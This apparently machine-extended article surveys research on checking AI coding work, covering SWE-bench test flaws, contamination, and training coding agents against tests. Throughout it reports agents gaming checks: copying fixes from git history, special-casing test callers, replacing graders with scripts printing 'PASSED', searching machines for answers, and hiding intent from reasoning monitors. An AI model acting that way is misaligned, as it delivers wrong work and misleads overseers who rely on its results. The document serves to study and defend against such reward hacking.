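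In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an agent improves code using one score, and an outer loop uses a second score, hidden from the agent, to decide which version of the agent to keep. The agent can't optimise the hidden score directly, but if the outer loop compares enough versions, it can also pick one that scored well by chance.

### When one verified construction is enough

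Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also selects the best of many candidates, but on some mathematical problems its scores have no noise. A person supplies a program that scores the candidates. Language models propose changes to the code that produces the candidates, and the best-scoring versions become the starting points for more changes. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) contrasts this kind of search, which improves a program for one task, with systems that improve the agent itself.

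One of the problems is to find how many equal balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12. In 11 dimensions nobody knew the answer, and in 2025 AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 balls, one more than the previous record.

A careless scoring program for this problem might allow balls to overlap by up to a billionth of their width, because computers usually store coordinates with rounding errors. A search that gets a higher score for every extra ball could then fit one in by making many of them overlap slightly. The resulting arrangement would pass the check but be invalid.

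AlphaEvolve's developers closed this loophole by using whole-number coordinates. Each point gives the direction of one ball from the centre. The arrangement is valid if the distance between any two points is at least as large as every point's distance from the centre. In the triangle formed by two points and the centre, the side between the points is then at least as long as the other two, so the angle at the centre is at least 60 degrees and the balls can touch but not overlap.

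In three dimensions, the 12 points (±1, ±1, 0), (±1, 0, ±1) and (0, ±1, ±1) satisfy this condition. Each has a squared distance of 2 from the centre, and the smallest squared distance between two of them is 1² + 1² = 2. The computer compares 2 with 2, without rounding. With decimals, it would compare two approximations of √2, and whoever writes the check might be tempted to add a tolerance.

The mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues, who tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025, reported that it exploited weak scoring programs. One weakness was testing a condition at only a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the program checks it at every multiple of 0.001. The search can find a function that dips below zero between those points. A stricter program could require that the slope never exceed 10 in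 either direction and that the value at every tested point be at least 0.005. Every point is within 0.0005 of a tested one, so the function can fall by at most 10 × 0.0005 = 0.005 from a tested value and never drops below zero. The stricter program therefore accepts no invalid functions, although it also rejects some valid ones.

Overfitting does no harm in these problems, because a result such as an arrangement of 593 balls never has to handle new inputs. The code that found the arrangement may contain numbers that work only in 11 dimensions, and it may fail completely in 12, but the arrangement is still valid. Overfitting matters for a kernel because it has to work on inputs that nobody has tried yet, and its score covers only a few. Trying a million candidates for an arrangement does no harm either, because the score is exact and no candidate can score well by chance.

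AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method since 1969. A program can prove that the method works for every pair of grids by expanding the formulas and checking that they match the definition of the product exactly. But finding out whether it runs faster on a particular processor still requires timing it there.

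## Bug fixes judged by unit tests: the SWE-bench benchmarks

For a bug fix, the old program can't supply the right answers, so developers usually rely on unit tests. The SWE-bench benchmarks provide the best evidence on how well such tests separate right fixes from wrong ones, because several groups have audited their tests task by task.

### How a bug report becomes a graded task

SWE-bench appeared in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a bug report, or issue, that the project has already resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the human fix, known as the gold patch, or the tests that came with it.

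OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the two sets of hidden tests that grade the agent's patch. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch, so they check whether the agent's patch fixes the bug. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the gold patch is applied, so they check whether the agent's patch has broken anything else. The agent solves the task only if every test in both sets passes.

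This method produces many tasks with little work because the projects' developers have already written the tests. But the developers wrote those tests to confirm one particular fix, and the benchmark uses them to judge fixes by agents that have read only the issue.

For example, one issue is about a diagram tool in Pylint, the Python linter, that ignores type hints. If a programmer declares that a variable holds text, the diagram should show this. The gold patch put the new code in a function called get_annotation, and the hidden tests import that function by name, although its name doesn't appear in the issue. An agent that solves the problem with a function called read_hint gets an import error before any test runs, so these tests are too strict. A test that checked only variables that hold text would be too weak, because a patch that labelled every variable as text would pass.

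*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a real task whose tests miss most of the feature. The task was to add a cache, which stores results for reuse, to Flipt, a tool that lets developers switch parts of a program on and off. The tests covered only what happens when something goes wrong, so a patch passes even if its saving function does nothing and its reading function always reports that it found nothing.

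### How SWE-bench Verified stopped working

In 2024 OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three of them labelled each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any one reported a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI selected 500 of the rest and released them as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original.

The screening seemed at first to have worked. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated that only 5% to 10% of the 500 tasks were flawed. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

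OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- 35.5% had tests that enforced details of the implementation, like the name get_annotation.
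- 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the issue didn't mention. One task from SymPy, the symbolic mathematics library, describes a single bug, but its tests cover three because the original pull request fixed three.
- 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so it is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, which is still well above Brand and Denain's estimate. Flawed tests are more common on harder tasks. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) flagged over-specified tests in 13% of tasks that developers expected to take under 15 minutes, and in 58% of those expected to take over an hour. A larger fix probably involves more names and choices that a test can depend on.

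OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that a model's training data included the benchmark's problems or answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce some of the fixes or details of the issues. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of the issue and the fix, including line numbers.

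Contamination makes a strict test easier to pass. One task from the web framework Django needs a parameter called edit_only, which the issue doesn't explicitly specify. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A model that hadn't been trained on Django's later code would have had to guess the name.

Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists a top score of 97% in September 2026. That is 15 failures in 500 tasks, so the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass. It may have passed some of these by guessing well from the surrounding code, but it probably passed many from memory.

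This is a clear case of drift. The 500 tasks and their tests stayed the same from 2024 to 2026, but newer models had trained on some of the answers. They could also solve most of the sound tasks, so flawed tasks made up a growing share of the remaining failures.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects written in Python, Go, JavaScript or TypeScript. Each task adds a list of requirements to the issue, partly so that the tests don't expect names the task never states. The best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

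In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI first ran an automated filter over the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, which flagged 286 tasks. It then had these tasks reviewed in two ways. Codex agents ran the tests and studied the nearby code to help judge whether a solver could reasonably infer a missing detail, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and formed their own view before reading the filter's analysis.

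The agents found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation five months after making it.

The two reviews differed most on weak tests. The engineers chose them as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Even the higher figure may be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts. Those records can lead someone to investigate a test that is too strict, but they are less likely to expose a weak test, which lets incorrect fixes pass.

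### How many tasks accept a wrong patch

A more direct way to find weak tests is to write wrong patches and see whether they pass. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had Claude Sonnet 4 do this for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to three patches per task meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. The model could read the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and up to the first 30 lines of the gold patch. Of its 127 patches, 25 passed, on 14 of the 49 tasks.

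Some of these patches were correct because the model had written the real fix. Rajan therefore compared each passing patch with the gold patch, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. On three tasks, every passing patch was the real fix. That left 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) where the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the gold patch.

The first version of the study lacked this check and reported 28.6%, which *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) quotes as 28.5%.

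One of the wrong patches, for the astronomy library Astropy, checked which function had called it and behaved correctly only when the caller was one of the two test functions. Another, for Django, applied encryption settings only to the exact file names in the test.

The result depends heavily on the attacker. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found such patches for 57.8% of the tasks on average, or 32.0% when it couldn't see the gold patch. A patch that differs from the gold patch may still be valid. If we count only differences on inputs that the issue describes, the rates fall to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. All 49 tasks come from Astropy and Django, so none of these rates is a good estimate for the full benchmark.

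These are the percentages of tasks on which a wrong patch can pass. The percentage of accepted patches that are wrong also depends on how often agents write such patches. Rajan measured both on DeepSWE, a benchmark with handwritten tests designed to accept any working solution. An attack succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks (8%), but when other models reviewed 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, they confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong.

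Both figures are lower bounds. *Veritas* (2026) deleted one piece of the gold patch at a time and found that, on 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks, at least one incomplete patch still received full marks.

Estimates of the share of accepted patches that are wrong also vary widely for SWE-bench. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites earlier studies that found 7.8% and 12.75%. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified and reran 11,041 patches that had passed. The new tests rejected 19.78% of them, and the top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. In one Django task, the fix had to convert a password to text. The original test tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

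Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues first had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because the tests depended on details of the gold patch. When Rajan had a model write tests to block the wrong patches, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result failed on the gold patch. None of these studies measures how often maintainers would reject a patch for other reasons, such as poor code quality. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines such rejections.

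### Passes that agents didn't earn

An agent can also submit a correct patch that it has copied. Programmers track changes to a project with a tool called git, and some SWE-bench Pro containers included git history from after the bug was fixed. In one task from Ansible, a tool for managing servers, an agent searched the history of a file, found the commit with the fix and printed it.

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) looked for such shortcuts in 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. A program first scanned each run for signs such as searches of git history or visits to outside websites. A language model then read the run and decided whether the agent had earned the pass, and a second one challenged the decision. If they disagreed, a different model made the final decision. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs by hand. They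 agreed on 31, and the automated verdict matched theirs on all 31.

An unearned pass counted as a violation only if there was evidence that the agent knowingly used a shortcut and that the shortcut mattered for the grade. The table gives the results for SWE-bench Pro. Each model's rate covers only tasks that it and the models it was compared with passed.

| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation | Share |
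|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% |

On the other four benchmarks, no model's rate was above 13%. The runs differed in their access to git history and the internet, so the low rates for the newest models may reflect tighter access rather than better behaviour. GPT-5.1 Codex also had 29 unearned passes without evidence of a deliberate shortcut.

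An agent that stops copying can get a lower score, and a leaderboard would show only the decline. Luo and colleagues had compared the two older Claude models on 49 tasks. Fable 5.1 failed 13 of them, and Fable 5 had committed a violation on 12 of those 13.

But an agent that copies a solution may have been able to solve the task without it. Dan and colleagues describe a model that copied the solutions to 351 tasks from GitHub, the site that hosts the projects. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them.

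### Repairing the benchmark

Luo and colleagues repaired three tasks as case studies, two from SWE-bench Pro and one about reconstructing a robot model. For the Ansible task, they removed the later commits from the container and replayed the agent's commands, which no longer retrieved the fix.

Replaying an old exploit tests only one route to the answer. In the other SWE-bench Pro task, an early repair blocked the git history but left a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere in the container. The replayed exploit failed, as intended, but one of seven new attempts found the copy. In the robot task, three models had downloaded the same file from different places, so the researchers blocked internet access altogether. After each repair, they now run new attempts and examine any that pass.

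In October 2026 Scale AI and Reflection AI released a repaired version of the whole public set. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. The 23 engineers spent a total of 404 hours on the work, which would cost about $36,000 at the $90 an hour used earlier.

Many of the repairs added a missing requirement to the instructions. In a task from the security scanner Vuls, the test required an application's name to appear as "Sample", but the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app". No agent had solved this task before the repair, but all five systems tested afterwards did. To check each edited instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch wrote a solution from the text alone. The edit went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

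The researchers also moved the grading to a clean container. The old grader ran in the same container as the agent, so an agent could replace the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". Some agents that couldn't download a library wrote a fake one outside their patch, and these fakes no longer count. On the repaired benchmark, the best system solves 99.4% of the tasks.

The second engineer's solution shows that a correct patch can pass the tests, but not that the tests reject incorrect ones. The engineers wrote almost no new tests and mostly discarded the tasks whose tests they judged too weak. Rajan later tried to get incorrect patches past the tests for 100 of the repaired tasks and succeeded on 23. One task required a security option that rejects untrusted arguments, and the incorrect patch rejected only the two arguments that appeared in the test.

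### What the same flaws do in a loop

When a benchmark rejects a correct patch, the agent's score drops by one task out of 731, or 0.14 percentage points. In a closed loop, the agent receives the rejection as feedback, which gives it a reason to change a correct patch.

This flaw makes a benchmark task nearly impossible, but in a loop it might sometimes add only one retry. The Pylint agent would see an error message that names the missing function get_annotation, so it could rename its own function and pass on the next attempt.

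A test that requires wrong behaviour does much more damage. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task from Flipt in which the tests came from a version with a bug. The operator IsNotOneOf, which should exclude the items on a list, did the same thing as IsOneOf. An agent that implements the operator correctly fails the test and, as with a faulty reference implementation, can pass only by adding the bug. If it keeps trying until the test passes, a company that uses the operator to offer a feature everywhere except Norway and Sweden will offer it only in those two countries.

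Another problem for closed loops in real projects is that a new bug has no fail-to-pass test yet. SWE-bench takes its tests from a fix that a person has already written. For a new bug, someone has to write the test first, and agents are not yet reliable at this. Rajan cites *SWEPatchTest* (2026), in which only 9.21% of test suites written by language models both accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones. It makes sense for a person to read the new test before the loop starts, since a mistake in it would affect every attempt.

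Repeated failure is also a reason to suspect the test. Suppose that 10% of tests reject all correct work, and that an agent passes each of the others with a probability of 80% per attempt. If attempts are independent and no wrong patch passes, the chance that the test is at fault rises quickly:

| Failures in a row | Chance that the test is at fault |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 74% |
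| 3 | 93% |

In practice the chance would rise more slowly, because some tasks with good tests are hard and the agent fails those repeatedly too. Still, after three failures it is probably better to have a person read the test than to let the agent continue, because if the test rejects all correct patches, only a wrong one can pass.

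## Training a coding agent against its tests: the Qwen experiment

A weak test can let a wrong patch into a project and, if it is also used as a training reward, change how the model approaches later tasks. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reinforces whatever the model did in its passing attempts, including how it found the fix. A model that passed by copying a fix becomes more likely to copy again, so a rare shortcut can become common. A test that rejects a correct patch makes a good approach less likely.

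*The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), the source of the three dimensions for judging a check, describes what happened when the Qwen team trained its Qwen-Turbo model this way.

### Filtering out bad tasks

The team built its training tasks from GitHub pull requests, much as SWE-bench does, and some of the tasks had similar flaws. One task's instruction was only "do-while loop", but its tests also required an operator that the instruction didn't mention. Another instruction referred the reader to a private Slack channel for details. A task from PlasmaPy, a physics library, was to fix a failing import, but its tests checked unrelated physics calculations. A fourth task's tests required the output to contain a spelling mistake.

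To filter out such tasks, the team used a model grader that could explore the project, run commands and read the tests. It rated whether the instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them. The match was harder to rate, and the grader did best when it was also given the human fix. On tasks labelled by people, it then found 87% of those with matching tests, but about a quarter of the tasks it rated as matching had tests that didn't match.

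Although the filter was imperfect, training on the filtered tasks improved scores on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, and left the score on SWE-bench Verified about the same. The team also found that tasks the model never solved were much more likely to be bad, which is further reason to suspect the test after repeated failures.

### The shortcuts that remained

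The team also hardened the environment by removing any project history from after the original pull request and cutting off the network for tasks that didn't need it. An automated review then checked Qwen-Turbo's attempts at the training tasks for seven kinds of suspicious behaviour.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
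| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Adapting the patch to the expected grader | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Changing how the tests run | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Searching outside sources for the fix | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Changing the tests or their expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| All attempts | 100% | 59.99% |

Five of the behaviours were associated with below-average pass rates, so hardening seems to have removed much of their advantage, though the model may also have used them mainly on hard tasks. Retrieving an existing solution was uncommon but was associated with the highest pass rate. This may be partly because the fixes that are easiest to find are for easy bugs.

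If the gap does come from retrieval, even a small advantage is enough to make retrieval much more common. Attempts without retrieval passed about 59.4% of the time, compared with 72.34% for attempts with it. If the model learned to imitate only its passing attempts in each round of training, the odds that it retrieves a solution would grow by a factor of 72.34 / 59.4, or about 1.22, per round. Retrieval would rise from 4% of attempts to 24% after 10 rounds and 70% after 20. Real training is more complicated, and the model's other attempts improve as well, but nothing in the reward would stop the increase.

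### The monitor

Hardening can't close every route, because a stronger model may find one that nobody anticipated. The team therefore added a monitor that examines the whole attempt as well as the final patch. It records the agent's commands, network connections and git operations, and every file the agent opens or edits. It compares this record with a list of risky patterns, such as opening a page that shows the original fix. If an attempt matches a pattern, the monitor lowers its reward, even if the patch passes.

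The list grows during training. At regular intervals, the team samples recent attempts, giving priority to those that passed or triggered the monitor. An AI reviewer checks these attempts for new shortcuts, and any that keep recurring go on the list before the next round.

The team compared models trained with and without the monitor on SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro. It called a pass "clean" if the attempt hadn't triggered the monitor. The table shows averages across the three benchmarks. The first and last rows follow from the team's published figures.

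| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| Passes with flagged behaviour | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Clean passes | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Attempts flagged | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Pass rate of unflagged attempts | 64.6% | 61.3% |

The model trained without the monitor has a raw pass rate almost 8 percentage points higher. That rate counts both clean and flagged passes, so a rise in one can hide a fall in the other. Late in the unmonitored run, the clean pass rate dropped sharply while the raw rate stayed high, because passes that used shortcuts had replaced clean ones.

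The drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model had lost its ability to fix bugs, because the clean rate counts every flagged pass as a failure, even on tasks the model could have solved without a shortcut. This effect can be large. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, found in an audit that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful fixes on SWE-bench Pro had come from retrieving the answer. Counting those fixes as failures would lower the model's score from 87.1% to about 32%, but it still scored 73.0% when Cursor sealed the git history and restricted internet access.

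Qwen-Turbo's clean rate of 40.22% without the monitor may be similarly misleading. Unflagged attempts passed about equally often in both versions, which suggests that the monitor mainly changed how the model worked rather than how well it could fix bugs. This comparison is rough because the unmonitored model may have taken shortcuts mostly on hard tasks, which would leave its unflagged attempts on easier ones.

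### What the monitor could miss

The Qwen team used the same monitor to apply the penalty in training and to identify clean passes afterwards. The fall in flagged passes could therefore mean that the model stopped taking shortcuts, or that it switched to ones the monitor doesn't detect. The team gives no error rate for the monitor. The fall in the raw pass rate is some evidence for the first explanation, because a model that had switched to undetected shortcuts would probably have kept more of its passes.

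A model that saw the fix in its training data may write it from memory, a shortcut that leaves no trace in a record of its actions. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) counts this as cheating and looks for it in the model's written reasoning.

But penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can make the reasoning less informative. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers added a monitor of the model's reasoning to the training reward. Under strong optimisation, the model kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid its intention. Actions are harder to disguise, since an agent has to make a network connection to download a solution.

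The monitor may also flag honest work. In its review of behaviours, the Qwen team classed one agent as tampering with tests for creating a new file in Django's test folder to reproduce a bug. The agent had acknowledged an instruction not to change the tests, but adding a test that reproduces a bug is normal practice. If the monitor is equally strict, the true clean rate without the monitor was higher than 40.22%.

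A more independent check would be to run both models in sealed containers, as Cursor did, and compare their raw pass rates. A person could also read a random sample of the passes the monitor marked clean.

### Do finished models still do this?

Qwen-Turbo was still in training, and a company might remove such habits before releasing a model. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested nine finished models, with three runs per task, on 20 hard tasks that don't appear in the public benchmarks. The tasks came from Linux, FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. The agents could read the code but not change it, and had no network access. Gui also removed all later commits from the project history, so the agents couldn't find the answer there. The experiment therefore measures only whether agents look for a shortcut.

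Nearly all of the eight models from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, Xiaomi and MiniMax went looking, and Gui sorts the attempts by severity. The mildest was searching the project's history for a later version, followed by searching git's internal storage for deleted commits. The most serious was searching the rest of the machine, which could expose other projects and passwords on a developer's own computer.

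Harder tasks tended to draw attempts from more models. Only two tasks drew none, and both were easy: correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a label for a file format. In one run on a difficult Linux bug, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere in the copied project. It searched at all three levels, found nothing and settled on its own plan.

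The ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, showed flagged behaviour on just one task, where it looked up installed packages. Gui considers this ordinary engineering because the task was to repair a build failure.

Gui believes models learn the habit in training environments that leak the answer. The Qwen results make this plausible, but Gui didn't train any models, so the study can't establish the cause. It also gives no overall rates, and some of the behaviour it counts, such as listing installed libraries, can be innocent. It leaves out OpenAI's and Qwen's models, so it can't show whether the monitor's effect lasted.

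### How much instructions help

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) measured how often an agent opened files planted as a shortcut. It added a folder containing the solution and the hidden tests to each of 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. A note in the folder described its contents. Software recorded every access, so nobody had to interpret the agent's behaviour. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent opened the planted files, depending on the instruction added to the task.

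| Model | No instruction | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid using an information leak | Don't access solution or test files | Don't read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

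The first column is the hardest to interpret because the agents had no instruction to stay out of the folder. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. Disclosing this is quite different from hiding a copied answer, but an automated check would have accepted the work in both cases.

Roth and colleagues consider the general warning in the second column the most realistic case, since people rarely know in advance which loophole an agent will find. This warning roughly halved the rate for four models and raised it for Gemini. In one run, Gemini reasoned about whether the planted solution was an exploit and concluded that using it was legitimate problem-solving.

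Banning access to solutions and tests worked much better, and writing such a rule doesn't require knowing where a leak is. Naming the exact folder worked no better for GLM-5.2 and worse for Gemini. In one run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that a ban on reading the files might still allow it to run them.

These rates are lower bounds, because the software detects only the planted shortcut. They also don't measure a general tendency to cheat. Roth and colleagues ran every model except Gemini on ImpossibleBench, where faulty tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by violating the instructions. The four models passed this way on 78% to 100% of tasks. On EvilGenie, another benchmark of reward hacking, none of them cheated on more than 2% of tasks. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four with the planted shortcut and the lowest on ImpossibleBench.

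A shortcut can also become a habit within one session, without any training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), three models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with the answer in a hidden file. Once a model had read the file, it almost always did so again in later games. A closed loop that handles many tasks can avoid this by starting a fresh session for each one.

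### Copying a shortcut that passed

A fresh session won't help if the agent can see what earlier agents did. Vaid, at Harvard Business School, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem from ImpossibleBench with one faulty test. The instructions told agents not to treat test inputs specially, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents in a team could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, which labelled any code that passed the tests as accepted.

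Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These groups formed naturally as the teams worked, so part of the gap may come from problems that tempted everyone. The effect was still large in an experiment where Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record showed. With no accepted cheat in the record, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 44% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 17% and GPT-4.1 9%. With one, the rates were 96%, 58% and 86%.

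The label explains part of the effect, since agents copied the same cheat much less often when the record called it rejected. But in a test with an AI reviewer that rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat still used it. Vaid suggests that agents learn from an accepted cheat both that it is allowed and how to do it. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission but leaves working code to copy.

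Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat. In all 84 cases, it reported the faulty test instead.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) found a much smaller average effect. The study placed 1,260 agents from seven models in teams with a scripted teammate. When the teammate announced that it had cheated, 66.2% of the agents cheated, compared with 62.9% when it said nothing and 55.7% when it said it had reported the problem honestly. Unlike in Vaid's experiment, the agents saw a chat message rather than accepted code.

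The average also hides large differences between models. The two Claude models never cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated, usually before the teammate had posted anything. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most easily influenced, cheating in 78.3% of runs with a silent teammate, 98.3% with a cheating one and 45.0% with an honest one.

In an experiment closer to everyday work, the developer Mawer (2026) planted an approved test hack in a project and ran Claude Code on it 200 times (*Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*). No run copied the hack. This fits the results for Claude in the other two experiments, but it is weak evidence about the models that did copy. Claude models may not always avoid copying, either. Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied hacks from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

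Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might help too, but Vaid didn't test this. Agents may not delete them on their own, since they didn't remove the planted hack in any of Mawer's 200 runs.

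## Testing the check before using it: an experiment with a known true reward

As with the Qwen team's clean passes, a score that rises during training can mean either that the model is doing better work or that it is exploiting the check. Only a separate measure of the work's true quality can distinguish the two, and most tasks have no such measure.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) chose a task small enough for a computer to work out the true quality of every answer. They trained a model against seven deliberately flawed checks and recorded both the check's score and the true score.

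### Which facts decided the verdict

The task concerns access rules that determine whether an AI agent may use a tool, for example to send an email. Ten facts describe each request, such as the user's role, where the data is going and whether it includes a password. A program checks the rules in order, and the first one that matches allows or blocks the request. The facts can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough to compute the result for every one.

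The model receives a request, the rules and the verdict, and writes two to four sentences explaining which facts led to that verdict. Another program picks out the facts the explanation cites and compares them with the request's minimal sufficient reasons. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of facts that guarantees the verdict whatever the other facts are, but no longer does if any fact is removed from the set.

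Suppose there are only three facts: the sender's role, whether the email contains a password, and whether the address is outside the company. The only rule blocks emails that send a password outside the company. An intern tries this, and the rule blocks the email. The password and the address guarantee that verdict, whatever the sender's role.

The true score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of cited facts that belong to a minimal reason, and recall is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation cites. The sufficiency check, one of the flawed checks, measures only how far the cited facts guarantee the verdict.

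| Facts cited | True score | Sufficiency check |
|---|---|---|
| Password and address | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Password only | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Password, address and role | 0.80 | 1.00 |

An explanation that cites every fact always gets a perfect score on the sufficiency check, because no uncited fact is left to change the verdict. A model can therefore get a perfect score without identifying which facts matter.

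### Seven flawed checks

Each flawed check changes one part of the exact scoring. Arunkumar and colleagues measured each check's selection error, the chance that it gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations. A tie counts as half an error, so a check that scores at random has a selection error of 0.5.

To measure this, they generated explanations of known quality for 60 requests. Some were faithful, and others left out half of the reason, cited every fact, cited only irrelevant facts, gave the wrong verdict, or gave no reasons.

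They then trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, for 150 steps against each check. The table shows its true score afterwards on 96 requests governed by rules it hadn't trained on. Its score before this training was 0.731. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs.

| Check | Flaw | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
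| Verdict only | Ignores the reasons | 0.453 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Doesn't penalise irrelevant facts | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Leaves out precision | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Random misreading, 5% | Gets each fact's cited status wrong 5% of the time | 0.080 | 0.821 |
| Random misreading, 15% | The same, 15% of the time | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random misreading, 30% | The same, 30% of the time | 0.351 | 0.641 |
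| Coarse categories | Treats some related facts as the same | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one rule | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Model grader | Has a language model pick out the cited facts | 0.090 | 0.865 |

### What the model learned

Training on the exact score raised the true score to a mean of 0.871, so the model could learn the task. With the sufficiency check, the first run ended with a reported score of 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations. The average number of facts cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. One explanation late in training cited eight facts when only three decided the verdict. Its true score was 0.55, but the check gave it a perfect score. The explanations used slightly fewer words as training went on, so a length limit wouldn't have caught the padding.

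The model learned almost nothing from the check that scored only the verdict. The training method generates eight explanations of the same request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The prompt already gave the verdict, so nearly every explanation stated it correctly. In 137 of the 150 steps, all eight explanations got the same score, which left no difference to learn from. A test suite that every attempt passes would have the same effect.

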